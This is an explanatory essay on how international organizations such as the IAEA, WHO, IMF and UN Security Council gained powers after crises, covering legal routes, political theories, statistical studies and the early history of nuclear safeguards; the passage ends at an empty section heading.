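# How international organizations' mandates grew after crises

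## What a mandate is and how it can legally grow

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty to do a shared job, such as agreeing on rules for aircraft that cross borders or lending to countries short of foreign currency. The governments that founded the main ones in the 1940s and 1950s mostly gave them narrow tasks and weak powers. Several now inspect, audit or bind states in ways the founders refused or never considered. Much of that growth followed a crisis, meaning a sudden, visible event that governments treat as evidence that existing arrangements have failed. This history matters now because anyone who proposes an international body for artificial intelligence with a modest mandate has to ask whether, and how, that mandate could later grow.

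A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that an organization has under its founding treaty and later legal instruments. Most of the evidence on how mandates grow comes from five organizations: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

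### What an organization consists of

All five organizations have a founding treaty, one or more governing bodies in which member states decide, a secretariat of permanent staff, and a budget. For example, the IAEA's founding treaty, called its Statute, gives every member one vote in an annual General Conference, while a smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions. A Director General heads the staff. No individual government may instruct the staff, but the Director General works "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The founders also wanted the permanent staff kept to a minimum. The Board proposes the budget, the Conference approves it by a two-thirds vote, and members pay shares based on the principles the United Nations uses to set its own members' shares. A task can therefore be lawful but not be carried out because too few governments will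 pay for it.

None of these parts has any authority that states did not put there. A state has the full set of rights and duties that international law recognizes. An organization has only those that follow from its aims and tasks, which its founding documents may state or merely imply and which practice may develop further, according to the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). (The Court is the UN's main judicial body, and its advisory opinions do not bind anyone, though governments and lawyers treat them as authoritative.)

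A state consents when it joins an organization, and it may have to sign a further agreement before a particular duty applies to it. It can also leave. An IAEA member that dislikes an amendment to the Statute, for example, may withdraw by written notice. But a government that joins a treaty that two-thirds of the members can amend consents in advance to changes it may later vote against. Much mandate growth depends on this kind of consent, which states gave years before anyone knew what it would cover.

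### Where the five began

The founding texts granted limited powers. The IAEA could apply safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nuclear material is not used for weapons) to items it had supplied itself, and its inspectors had strong rights there, including access "at all times to all places and data" that the Statute placed under safeguards. It could apply safeguards to anything else only if the state or the parties to a supply arrangement asked it to. The Chicago Convention of 1944 (reproduced by the legal database PacLII), which created ICAO, let the organization adopt technical standards, but a state that found a standard impracticable had only to report how its own practice differed. If ICAO's Council thought a country's airports were inadequate, it could make recommendations, but the state broke no rule by ignoring them.

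The International Maritime Organization (IMO) started with the weakest mandate. According to IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, the 1948 text limited the organization to functions that were "consultative and advisory", mentioned safety only briefly and left out marine pollution. It focused on the economic aim of ending discrimination and unfair practices in shipping, which some governments saw as dangerous interference in free enterprise. The IMO's short history instead emphasizes a long-standing wish for a permanent body to promote safety at sea. Both accounts may be true, since the negotiators may not have written down what the proposers wanted. The convention took ten years to enter into force.

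| Organization | Founding treaty | Original task | What it could not do at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Opened for signature 1956, in force 1957 | Spread peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that its own assistance served no military purpose | Inspect a state's other nuclear activities without a request |
| ICAO | Signed 1944, in force 1947 | Develop international air navigation and set technical standards for it | Make a state apply a standard, or audit its safety oversight uninvited |
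| WHO | Signed 1946, in force 1948 | Direct and coordinate international health work | Give emergency aid in a country without its government's request or acceptance |
| IMF | Agreed 1944, in force 1945 | Promote stable exchange rates and lend to members with payments problems | Oppose a needed change in a currency's value because of the member's domestic policies |
| IMO | Adopted 1948, in force 1958 | Advise governments on shipping, chiefly on discrimination and restrictive practices | Go beyond consultation and advice; it had no task on pollution |

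### Five dimensions of growth

An organization may look much stronger by one measure and unchanged by another. Mandate growth here means a lasting gain on at least one of five dimensions.

Subject matter is the range of problems an organization may deal with, which grows when, for example, a shipping body takes up pollution. Duties on states are what members must do, as opposed to what the organization may advise. Access to information matters because an organization can check very little if it sees only what governments choose to show it. Under the IAEA Statute, members were originally asked for such information "as would, in the judgement of the member, be helpful". Power to act without consent covers anything an organization may do in or to a state that has not agreed to that particular step. Resources are money, staff and equipment, and an increase must last to count, which excludes a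 one-off emergency grant.

An international organization can lose power to act without consent while gaining access to information, as the IMF did. *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), the original text in "The World and Japan" Database, let the Fund object to a change in the official value of a member's currency if that change, added to any earlier ones, came to more than ten percent of the initial value. A member that went ahead anyway lost access to the Fund's money unless the Fund decided otherwise. The International Monetary Fund's *Articles of Agreement* (1993) lists three amendments. The second, effective in April 1978, let members choose their own exchange arrangements, which ended the Fund's power to object. It also gave the Fund the job of surveillance over members' exchange-rate policies and required members to supply the information it needed.

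### The legal routes, from most fresh consent to least

An organization can gain powers in eight ways, listed here from most to least new agreement needed from states: a new treaty, an optional protocol, a formal amendment, tacit acceptance, an opt-out rule, a decision by an assembly or board, reinterpretation of an existing power, and action by the secretariat alone.

A new treaty binds only the states that ratify it, even if the organization that administers it has many more members. The Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, also gave it functions under two air services agreements from the same conference, and members that had not accepted an agreement could not vote on questions arising under it. An optional protocol works similarly on a smaller scale. It adds duties to an existing treaty or agreement, and each state decides whether to accept them. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which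 gives inspectors more information and access, is voluntary in this sense.

Formal amendment changes the founding treaty. At the IAEA, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference approve it and two-thirds of all members accept it under their own constitutional procedures. The WHO has a similar rule. At ICAO, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, although the Assembly can decide that a state that fails to ratify by a deadline loses its membership.

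Amending a founding treaty is slow. The WHO's assembly adopted an amendment in May 1998 that entered into force in September 2005, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*. The IMF's governors approved one in December 2010 that took effect in January 2016, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Articles of Agreement* (2020). In shipping, most of the changes adopted in 1975 took six and a half years to enter into force, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendments to the Convention on the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1982), and a set adopted in 1993 took nine years, according to the Centre for International Law's *1948 Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1948). A government that wants to respond to a crisis while people still remember it will look for a quicker route.

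The IAEA's inspection powers also grew a great deal over the decades, but not through the amendments listed in a foreword to its Statute, in a copy hosted by UN-Oceans (a UN coordination group). Those amendments took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and all three changed Article VI, which governs the make-up of the agency's Board.

Under tacit acceptance, a treaty amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, so a government that does nothing has agreed. Shipping treaties use this method widely. An opt-out rule also treats silence as agreement, but each state's objection applies only to itself. For example, WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in May 2022. According to a WHO notice published by the Government of Canada, the amendments would enter into force on 31 May 2024, and states could reject them or make reservations. ICAO's technical annexes combine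 the two methods. Two-thirds of the Council must vote for an annex, which then takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval. After that, any state can still depart from a standard by giving notice.

A decision by an assembly or board needs no ratification. At the IAEA, most Board decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. Such votes can start a programme, set up a committee or fund new staff. A government that loses the vote has no separate chance to refuse, although it may still be able to keep inspectors out if their entry depends on its agreement. In principle the vote has to stay within the treaty, which is one reason governing bodies present a new activity as a better reading of an old clause. This is reinterpretation, in which members come to understand the text more broadly without changing it. The line between decision and reinterpretation is blurry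 in practice, because a board will often adopt the new reading by vote. The last route is action by the secretariat alone, in which officials start something and the members later approve, tolerate or stop it.

This order ranks the routes by consent, not by effect. A treaty with few parties may change less than a board vote that applies to everyone. A treaty does give legal security, though. The routes at the other end of the list are quick partly because they leave more room for a member to argue later that the organization had no right to act.

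### Implied powers and their limit

That argument depends on how an organization can hold a power that its treaty does not mention. The Court addressed this question in 1949, after a series of attacks on people working for the UN. The best-known victim was Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, whom gunmen killed in Jerusalem in September 1948. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring an international claim against the government responsible, both for its own losses and for those of the victim or the victim's family. The UN Charter did not settle the matter.

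The International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring claims both for harm to itself and on behalf of victims who had worked for it. The Court reasoned that the Charter had given the UN organs and special tasks and had obliged members to assist it, so the UN must be a legal person with rights of its own that members have to respect. The UN must also be able to bring its own claims, because it could not do its work if every claim needed joint action by "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices". To justify claims on behalf of victims, the Court held that an organization has the powers that its treaty confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The UN sends people into dangerous places, and they can work independently only if they need not rely on their own governments for protection, so the Court concluded that the UN must be able to claim for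 them. The editorial comment *Jural Personality of the United Nations* describes the Court as going beyond the Charter's articles on legal capacity, since it allowed claims even against governments outside the UN.

In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice set a limit on how far a mandate can grow. The WHO's assembly had asked the Court in 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of such weapons and prepare for them. But those effects are the same whether the use is lawful or not, so the WHO did not need to know the law to do its job. Unlike states, international organizations have no general competence. Under the "principle of speciality",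 their powers extend only as far as the common interests that states entrusted to them. Disarmament and the use of force belonged to the UN proper, and the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day.

Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's work and that the WHO needed the legal answer for that purpose, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). The majority replied that if an effect on health were enough to bring a question within the WHO's competence, the notion of a specialized agency would mean almost nothing. The majority's point seems stronger, because almost every subject affects health. Judge Oda noted that the WHO's own Legal Counsel had repeatedly told delegates that the question lay outside the organization's competence.

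The two opinions are easier to reconcile if one considers that the UN wanted a power to carry out work the Charter had already given it, while the WHO wanted to take up a new subject. The doctrine of implied powers supports the first kind of claim much more readily than the second. An organization's practice can also widen the reading of its treaty, but only where it establishes that the members agree, and the Court held that a single resolution, adopted over opposition, was not enough. A majority cannot validate a decision outside the organization's powers, even by following every rule of procedure.

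However, these limits matter only if someone invokes them. Each organ initially decides its own jurisdiction, and the Court can give an advisory opinion only when an authorized body asks for one. If the important members accept a broad reading of the mandate, a court may never review it.

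## Explanations of why crises enlarge mandates

Political scientists disagree about why mandates grow after crises in particular, which legal room to grow does not explain. Their explanations differ on who starts a change, how fast it happens and whether it lasts, so each can be tested against the historical record.

### Six explanations

Ernst Haas, who studied European integration in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that governments cooperating on one subject find they cannot finish the job without cooperating on a related one. He called this spillover. For example, countries that merge their coal markets soon have to agree on rail freight rates, because a railway that charges foreigners more can undo the common market. On this view, a crisis mostly exposes an existing need for wider cooperation.

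Governments often leave an obvious need unmet. In *Is global governance fit for crisis?*, Faude and Abbott compare the 2008 financial crisis with COVID-19. In the financial crisis, the IMF could provide emergency money, trade rules discouraged protectionism, and the G20 group of large economies coordinated quickly. In the pandemic, the WHO had no enforcement powers, and rich countries bypassed the joint scheme for sharing vaccines. Governments badly needed cooperation both times, so need alone does not explain why the responses differed.

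Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain American policy. Politicians can attend to only a few problems at once, and changing a policy takes effort, so most policies stay the same for years and then change abruptly. A related idea is the focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a problem and gives advocates a chance to push a solution they already had. Another is the critical juncture, a short period when choices are unusually open and shape what comes later.

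Randall Stone puts more weight on power. He argues that powerful states accept an organization's formal rules in ordinary times but take informal control when their own interests are at stake. On this account, a crisis enlarges a mandate if a great power has a use for a larger one.

Darren Hawkins and co-authors compare an organization to an agent that states have hired. States may deliberately give the agent more to do, or its staff may exploit vague instructions and weak supervision to do things the states did not want. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore focus instead on the secretariat. Its officials have authority as experts, and they tend, often sincerely, to define problems in ways that call for more work by their own organization.

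Both of these accounts describe growth without formal approval as slow and hard to notice. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) calls this mission creep and argues that some organizations instead expand their powers suddenly and openly in emergencies. He calls this an authority leap.

| Explanation | Who starts the change | How fast it comes | Whether it lasts |
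|---|---|---|---|
| Functional need | Governments, officials or interest groups that run into a related problem | Gradually | As long as the need does |
| Punctuated change | Whoever has a proposal ready when attention shifts | Suddenly, after long stability | Usually, since the new policy is as hard to change as the old one was |
| Great-power interest | One or a few powerful states | Quickly, when their interests are at stake | While it suits them |
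| Delegation | States, or staff whom states supervise poorly | Suddenly by formal decision, slowly otherwise | Until states change the terms |
| Bureaucratic expansion | Officials | Slowly | Usually, because it becomes routine |
| Authority leap | Officials or a governing body, with powerful states at least acquiescing | Suddenly | Often, though opponents sometimes reverse it |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same episode. For instance, a great power may want a change that officials have been proposing for years.

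### How an authority leap works

Kreuder-Sonnen treats an organization's founding treaty as a simple constitution that limits whoever holds authority. Horizontal limits divide power among bodies, so that an executive body does not also make laws. Vertical limits protect those subject to the authority, such as states with sovereign rights or individuals with a right to a hearing. An authority leap loosens both kinds of limit, and its supporters justify it as necessary to meet an exceptional threat. Few people can dispute this at the time, because executives usually have the best information and critics who raise side effects seem to be ignoring the main danger.

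Unlike a national government, an international organization cannot back its emergency measures with force. It depends on its members' continued recognition, and its staff have to worry about states that could cut its funds. Kreuder-Sonnen therefore argues that a leap in authority can happen only if the most powerful members at least acquiesce. They may act through a body in which they sit, get officials to act for them, or let officials go ahead, as he thinks they did with the WHO during the SARS outbreak of 2003. But China objected fiercely to the WHO's conduct, so his claim fits the case only if China was not among the states whose consent mattered.

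UN Security Council Resolution 1373 is an example of powerful states leading a sudden expansion of a mandate. The Council adopted it without public debate less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered every state to criminalize financial or logistical support for terrorists, freeze the assets of people involved in terrorism and tighten border controls.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose binding measures in response to a threat to peace. Until 2001, lawyers had mostly read this as a power to deal with particular situations. Resolution 1373 applied to all states, concerned terrorism in general and had no end date, which made it look much more like legislation. It also bound all states to some provisions of a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. States had previously been free to decide whether to join that treaty, and only a minority of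 UN members had signed and ratified it by the time of the September 11 attacks.

American officials wrote most of the resolution, with occasional British help. Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador to the UN, reportedly said of the mood on the Security Council: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The United States did not have to change anything at home, while governments in some smaller developing countries used the new rules against their domestic opponents. Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers. Its permanent members have always maintained that the Charter allowed the resolution.

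The European Central Bank, which runs monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, had price stability as its main task. The EU treaties barred it from lending to governments or buying debt directly from them, because governments might borrow carelessly if they expected a rescue. In 2010, with Greece close to default, the Bank began buying government bonds, which its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, called an "exceptional intervention". In 2012 his successor, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the Bank announced a further bond-buying programme. It had in effect become a lender of last resort to governments. It also attached conditions to its help, partly through the "Troika" with the European Commission and the IMF, and so became involved in budgets and labour law, which the treaties left to national governments.

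Mission creep is a poor explanation for the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Bank had to act in public, because the programmes could calm investors only if investors knew about them. It also was not escaping the control of the states that had created it. Germany's central bank opposed the purchases, but Kreuder-Sonnen reports that the German government, reluctant at first, came to support them, as most other euro-area governments did. The legal breach is less clear than the political change, because the Bank bought the bonds from investors rather than directly from governments, so its defenders could argue that it had kept to the wording of the treaty.

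Other scholars think the language of emergency rule is exaggerated. Astrid Séville, writing in the forum *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), argues that no recent event in the Western democracies has suspended all existing legal norms, as a true state of exception would. She prefers to speak of crises. This is mostly an objection to the label, since the Council still acquired and kept a way of making general rules.

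### Why some emergency powers last

Emergency powers are said to outlast the emergency, a pattern scholars call the ratchet effect. Kreuder-Sonnen gives three reasons to expect it to be stronger in international organizations than within states. First, the powerful members that allowed an organization to expand its powers usually benefit from the expansion, and they also have the most say over whether to reverse it. Second, voting rules that require unanimity or a large majority make existing arrangements hard to change. Third, international law can change through practice, so an irregular act that most states tolerate becomes a precedent for the next one.

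The Security Council used its precedent in 2004, when it passed Resolution 1540 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A sizeable group of states, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, protested that the Charter did not let the Council legislate, and they won a few changes of wording. When the Council legislated again in 2014, in a resolution on foreign fighters, hardly anyone outside universities objected. In Europe, an amendment to the EU treaties in 2011 allowed a permanent rescue fund for euro members, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fund in 2012. This settled whether the fund was legal, but not whether the European Central Bank's bond purchases were.

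Powers gained in a crisis do not always last. After the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council also expanded its use of blacklists, which imposed severe sanctions on named terrorism suspects who had no legal remedy. Over the following decade it had to accept a series of limits on this power. In a later book, Kreuder-Sonnen developed a theory of why some emergency powers last and others are cut back, which he outlines in E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*. In his account, those who gained from a power and those who lost by it both try to persuade the other members. The power survives if its defenders can argue believably that it is proportionate, meaning that the threat requires it, that it works and that it does not do excessive harm. Whether the facts seem to support the argument matters more than who makes it.

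In 2004, when states fought over the Security Council's lawmaking, terrorism still seemed an acute threat, and the measures interfered only with state sovereignty. The dispute over the Council's blacklists peaked between 2006 and 2012, after the sense of crisis had faded. The blacklists also denied individuals a fair hearing, a right that almost everyone accepts, and a Canadian court compared the system to Kafka's *The Trial*. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measures that implemented the sanctions, and after that and later judgments the Security Council gradually made concessions.

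The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers. Their consent may therefore be necessary for a leap, but it does not ensure that the leap lasts. The WHO's record is similarly mixed. It gained permanent powers after SARS but lost some freedom of action after the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. The theory is plausible, but it rests on six cases from three organizations. Knowing which powers survived may also bias a researcher's judgment of which arguments had seemed convincing.

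### What the statistical studies found

Case studies like these can show that authority leaps happen, but measuring how often they happen requires a larger sample. Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledges this limit in his 2019 study. He chose his cases to show that leaps occur in very different organizations, and he leaves open when a crisis will produce one.

*Stability and change in international policy-making*, a 2016 draft by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, tested whether organizations change their priorities in jumps. The researchers used keywords to sort 18,523 decisions by topic with a computer program, then calculated how much each main topic's share of the agenda changed from year to year. The decisions were made between 1980 and 2015 by the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation and the UN. If organizations adjusted smoothly to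 events, the changes would roughly follow a normal curve, but if they neglected problems for years and then reacted suddenly, there would be more tiny and enormous changes than a normal curve predicts. L-kurtosis, a statistic that measures this pattern, is 0.123 for a normal curve and ranged from 0.228 (the EU) to 0.355 (the UN) for the five organizations.

The jumps were also more pronounced where strict voting rules, a large membership or members' very different interests made decisions harder. The correlation was 0.93, but it means little with only five organizations. The published article, Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017), *Stability and change in international policy-making*, reports the same two conclusions. *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* repeats the test with 13 organizations and about 37,000 hand-coded decisions, and finds a weaker but still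 substantial correlation of 0.73 (p < 0.01).

These results support the idea that international policy moves in bursts, but they are much weaker evidence about how mandates change. An organization can triple its resolutions on security without gaining any power, and only 3.6 percent of the decisions in the larger dataset concerned an organization's own basic rules or structure. The share of decisions that were legally binding also fell, from more than 80 percent in the 1980s to 52 percent after 2000, even as total output tended to rise. The researchers did not check whether a crisis came before each jump, and they studied only organizations that deal with many subjects, which leaves out specialized bodies such as the IAEA and ICAO.

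Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, used the websites of 75 organizations to score how each responded to COVID-19 between March and June 2020, on a scale from 0 to 5. Twenty-two did nothing or only issued statements, 35 carried on with their existing tasks and tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new instruments. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe started providing humanitarian aid, for example, while the World Trade Organization offered little beyond trade statistics.

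The researchers used ordered logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes, to explain the variation. Organizations with larger staffs were more likely to expand. The coefficient on log staff size was 0.495, significant at the 5 percent level, and the researchers calculate that an organization with ten times the staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond at all. General-purpose organizations also expanded more than specialized ones, with a coefficient of about 2 in every version of the model.

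Formal authority mattered less than the researchers had expected. They measured it with a dataset by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues, which scores 78 major organizations on delegation (powers that states hand to an independent body such as a secretariat) and pooling (decisions that states make jointly, for example by majority vote). Neither overall score predicted expansion. A secretariat's power to propose policy had a positive effect in one model, but only at the 10 percent level. Whether both China and the United States were members also made no significant difference, although the researchers concede that this is a crude measure of great-power rivalry.

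This study is the best statistical evidence for the view that officials drive growth, but it may overstate how active large secretariats are, because they can usually keep fuller websites. It also covers only four months, so it can't show whether an emergency programme that began in April still existed two years later.

Kreuder-Sonnen and Hofmann, in *The imperfect elasticity of global governance*, expect much of the growth in mandates after a crisis to reverse. In an intense crisis, they argue, blame and contradictory demands hold back the organization at the centre of attention, while less prominent organizations move into the space it leaves. When the crisis eases, each returns most of the way to its old role. They apply this argument to the WHO, the EU, the World Food Programme and NATO during COVID-19. It seems to conflict with Debre and Dijkstra, who count the WHO among the organizations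 that used the pandemic to take on new work, in its case managing global supply chains. Both could be right if the WHO was gaining practical work while losing political support.

### Do crises only speed up reform?

A sceptic might argue that crises don't cause the mandate growth that follows them, because the reforms were already on the way. Good evidence supports part of this argument. The financing rules in Resolution 1373 came from a treaty that diplomats had finished two years earlier. WHO members had discussed revising their health regulations for years before SARS emerged. Governments that act within weeks of a crisis nearly always use something drafted earlier.

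Many reforms are drafted but never adopted, so a crisis can do more than speed up changes already under way. The 1999 treaty on terrorist financing bound only the states that chose to join, and faster ratification would not have changed that. The Security Council's 2001 resolution bound even states that had never agreed to the treaty. The WHO talks on revising the International Health Regulations had stalled until SARS, along with the secretariat's apparent success in containing it, persuaded reluctant governments. The European Central Bank is the strongest counterexample, since the treaties had deliberately kept it from rescuing governments and it is hard to see what reform the crisis could have been speeding up.

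Sceptics therefore seem right that the content of reforms predates the crisis, but mostly wrong to deny that the crisis gives reforms their force. In other cases, the crisis's effect depends on whether the proposal was already gaining support, and whether the final rules went further than the draft or bound states that had been holding out. If a draft was already heading for adoption, the crisis only sped up the process.

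### The bias in famous successes

A harder problem is that people mostly study crises that changed something. Looking only at the 18 organizations that expanded during COVID-19 might suggest that pandemics make organizations grow, but the other 57 went through the same pandemic without expanding. Even the full figure of 18 out of 75 can't be used to estimate how often crises enlarge mandates, because it covers early initiatives rather than lasting powers, and because few crises reach every country at once.

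Well-known organizations are also an unusual group. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, argues that many international organizations become "zombies", which continue to operate but make no progress towards their goals. Few people write histories of how those organizations handled an emergency. Disasters that governments ignored are also missing from the sample, because they are not called crises even though they are cases where a disaster failed to enlarge a mandate. And disasters and scares are so common that one can usually be found shortly before any reform.

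Kreuder-Sonnen notes that many cross-border crises of recent decades could have led to bold intervention by an international organization but did not, and that in others the organization managed with its ordinary powers. A fair test of whether crises enlarge mandates would first list crises, including those that led to no new powers, and then look at what each organization gained.

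## How a treaty enlarged nuclear inspections before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency made its largest early gain in inspection powers without a disaster to prompt it. In the 1960s, its inspectors could check only the reactors, equipment and nuclear material that a state had agreed to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Governments accepted this broader duty only with tight limits on where inspectors could go.

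### Safeguards on single items

The IAEA's founders expected it to handle a good deal of nuclear material itself. Under its Statute, members could deposit uranium and plutonium with the agency, which would pass them on to approved projects and check how the recipients used them. In practice, exporting countries mostly dealt with their customers directly, and some sent their own inspectors. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how these countries gradually handed the inspections over to the agency. The agency's own first case was JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium supplied through the IAEA. Agency staff wrote special procedures for the reactor in 1959.

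The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a general safeguards system in January 1961, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), usually known as INFCIRC/26. The system covered reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, the material in them and small research facilities. Safeguards applied to particular items, such as a reactor the agency had helped to supply or the plutonium that its fuel produced. A state with a peaceful stock of less than a kilogram of plutonium or fully enriched uranium sent one routine report a year and received no routine inspections.

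The Board had promised to review these rules after two years, and the nuclear industry was expanding beyond what they covered. The Board extended them to large reactors in 1964. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), the Board also set up a working group in February 1964 to review the whole system, and provisionally approved the group's revision a year later. This revision became INFCIRC/66. In 1966 the Board added rules for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 it added rules for plants that convert nuclear material and make it into fuel. The functional explanation of mandate growth fits this period well, since each extension followed the arrival of a new kind of plant.

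Under INFCIRC/66, as under the Statute, the IAEA could inspect only what it had supplied or what states had asked it to check. *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (IAEA, 1968) also required the state to sign a safeguards agreement in each case.

Safeguards could spread from one item to another. If a country put uranium it had mined itself into a safeguarded reactor, both the uranium and the plutonium made from it came under safeguards. But the same country could lawfully build a second reactor with its own technology and fuel, and inspectors had no right to enter it.

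Inspectors had strong rights within the plants they could inspect. The IAEA based the number of visits on "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms enriched to 20 percent count as four. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram received no routine inspections, and one with 55 to 60 could receive twelve a year. Above 60, inspectors had a right of access at all times. For reprocessing plants, that right began at five. If something unforeseen required immediate action, the agency could also carry out a special inspection and explain it to the Board afterwards.

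### The treaty turns a request into a duty

In October 1958, Ireland asked the UN General Assembly to address the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject. The United States and the Soviet Union each produced a draft treaty in 1965 and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Carlson and colleagues note that these drafts left Article III, on inspection, blank. The Assembly adopted a complete text in June 1968, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970.

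The finished Article III, in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required each state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it controlled them. Each state had to start negotiating an agreement with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or on joining if it joined later. The agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 did not have to accept safeguards.

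States could already request safeguards under the IAEA's Statute, so expanding inspections did not require an amendment. Mexico had asked for safeguards on all of its nuclear activities under a Latin American treaty, and its agreement, which took effect in September 1968, still followed the INFCIRC/66 pattern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its members to do what Mexico had done by choice, which gave the agency a much larger job even though the treaty was not its own.

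Fear of nuclear war surely played some part in the treaty's creation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964 came before the first drafts. But Ireland had raised the problem of proliferation years earlier, and Carlson and colleagues trace the growing concern to the spread of civilian nuclear technology, which more and more states could have turned to military use. The crises probably added urgency to an idea that already had wide support. Great-power interest was also a major reason for the treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons while limiting other states.

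The treaty left the details of inspection to the agency. In April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all members, to decide what the new agreements should contain. Nearly 50 states took part, and the committee finished in March 1971 after 82 meetings. It produced INFCIRC/153, formally the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which is a template for these agreements. A state is bound only when its own agreement based on the template, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, enters into force.

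### How INFCIRC/153 works

A state first sets up a national system to measure and record its nuclear material, then sends the IAEA an initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility. The agency uses these reports to build an inventory of all the material under safeguards in the country. Inspectors can make ad hoc inspections to check the initial report, and at this stage they may go to any location where the report indicates that nuclear material is present.

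The agency then divides the facilities into "material balance areas", where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps a running account for each area and periodically takes a physical inventory, which means measuring what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measured stock is the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

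If a plant starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 45 and ships 48, its books should show 117 kilograms. If the staff measure only 116.2, then 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for. This doesn't prove theft, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. A gap of 0.8 kilograms is unremarkable if the combined measurement uncertainty is about one kilogram, but someone has to explain it if the uncertainty is only 0.1. The agency must therefore state the limits of accuracy along with the figure. Inspectors also check the operator's numbers by auditing the records, counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories.

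To decide how large a loss matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", the amount of material from which one could not rule out the making of one nuclear weapon. It allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is not the same as the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. A second measure, the timeliness goal, sets how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. It roughly follows the time a state would need to turn the material into a usable form for a weapon. Carlson and colleagues give these values:

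| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tons | 1 year |

The 0.8 kilograms in the example is a tenth of a significant quantity. But accountancy becomes less useful as plants get bigger. At a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error would mean an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues report that experts foresaw this problem at large reprocessing plants, where inspectors could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year from the accounts alone.

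An annual balance is also too infrequent to ensure that a sudden removal of separated plutonium is detected within a month. The agency therefore supplements the accounts with containment and surveillance. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install surveillance equipment to tell between inventories whether anyone has moved the material.

Most inspections are routine. Inspectors may visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance by the state and the agency, where they can obtain all the information they need in normal conditions. They usually give a day's notice at plants handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice at most other sites, though they may make some visits unannounced. The IAEA template also caps the total effort, for example at a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days, for each larger reactor.

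If the state's information seems inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, which may extend to other places. It must first consult the state and get its agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, but the Board can demand immediate action if it finds such action "essential and urgent". If the Board concludes that the agency can't verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

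### What governments gave up for wider coverage

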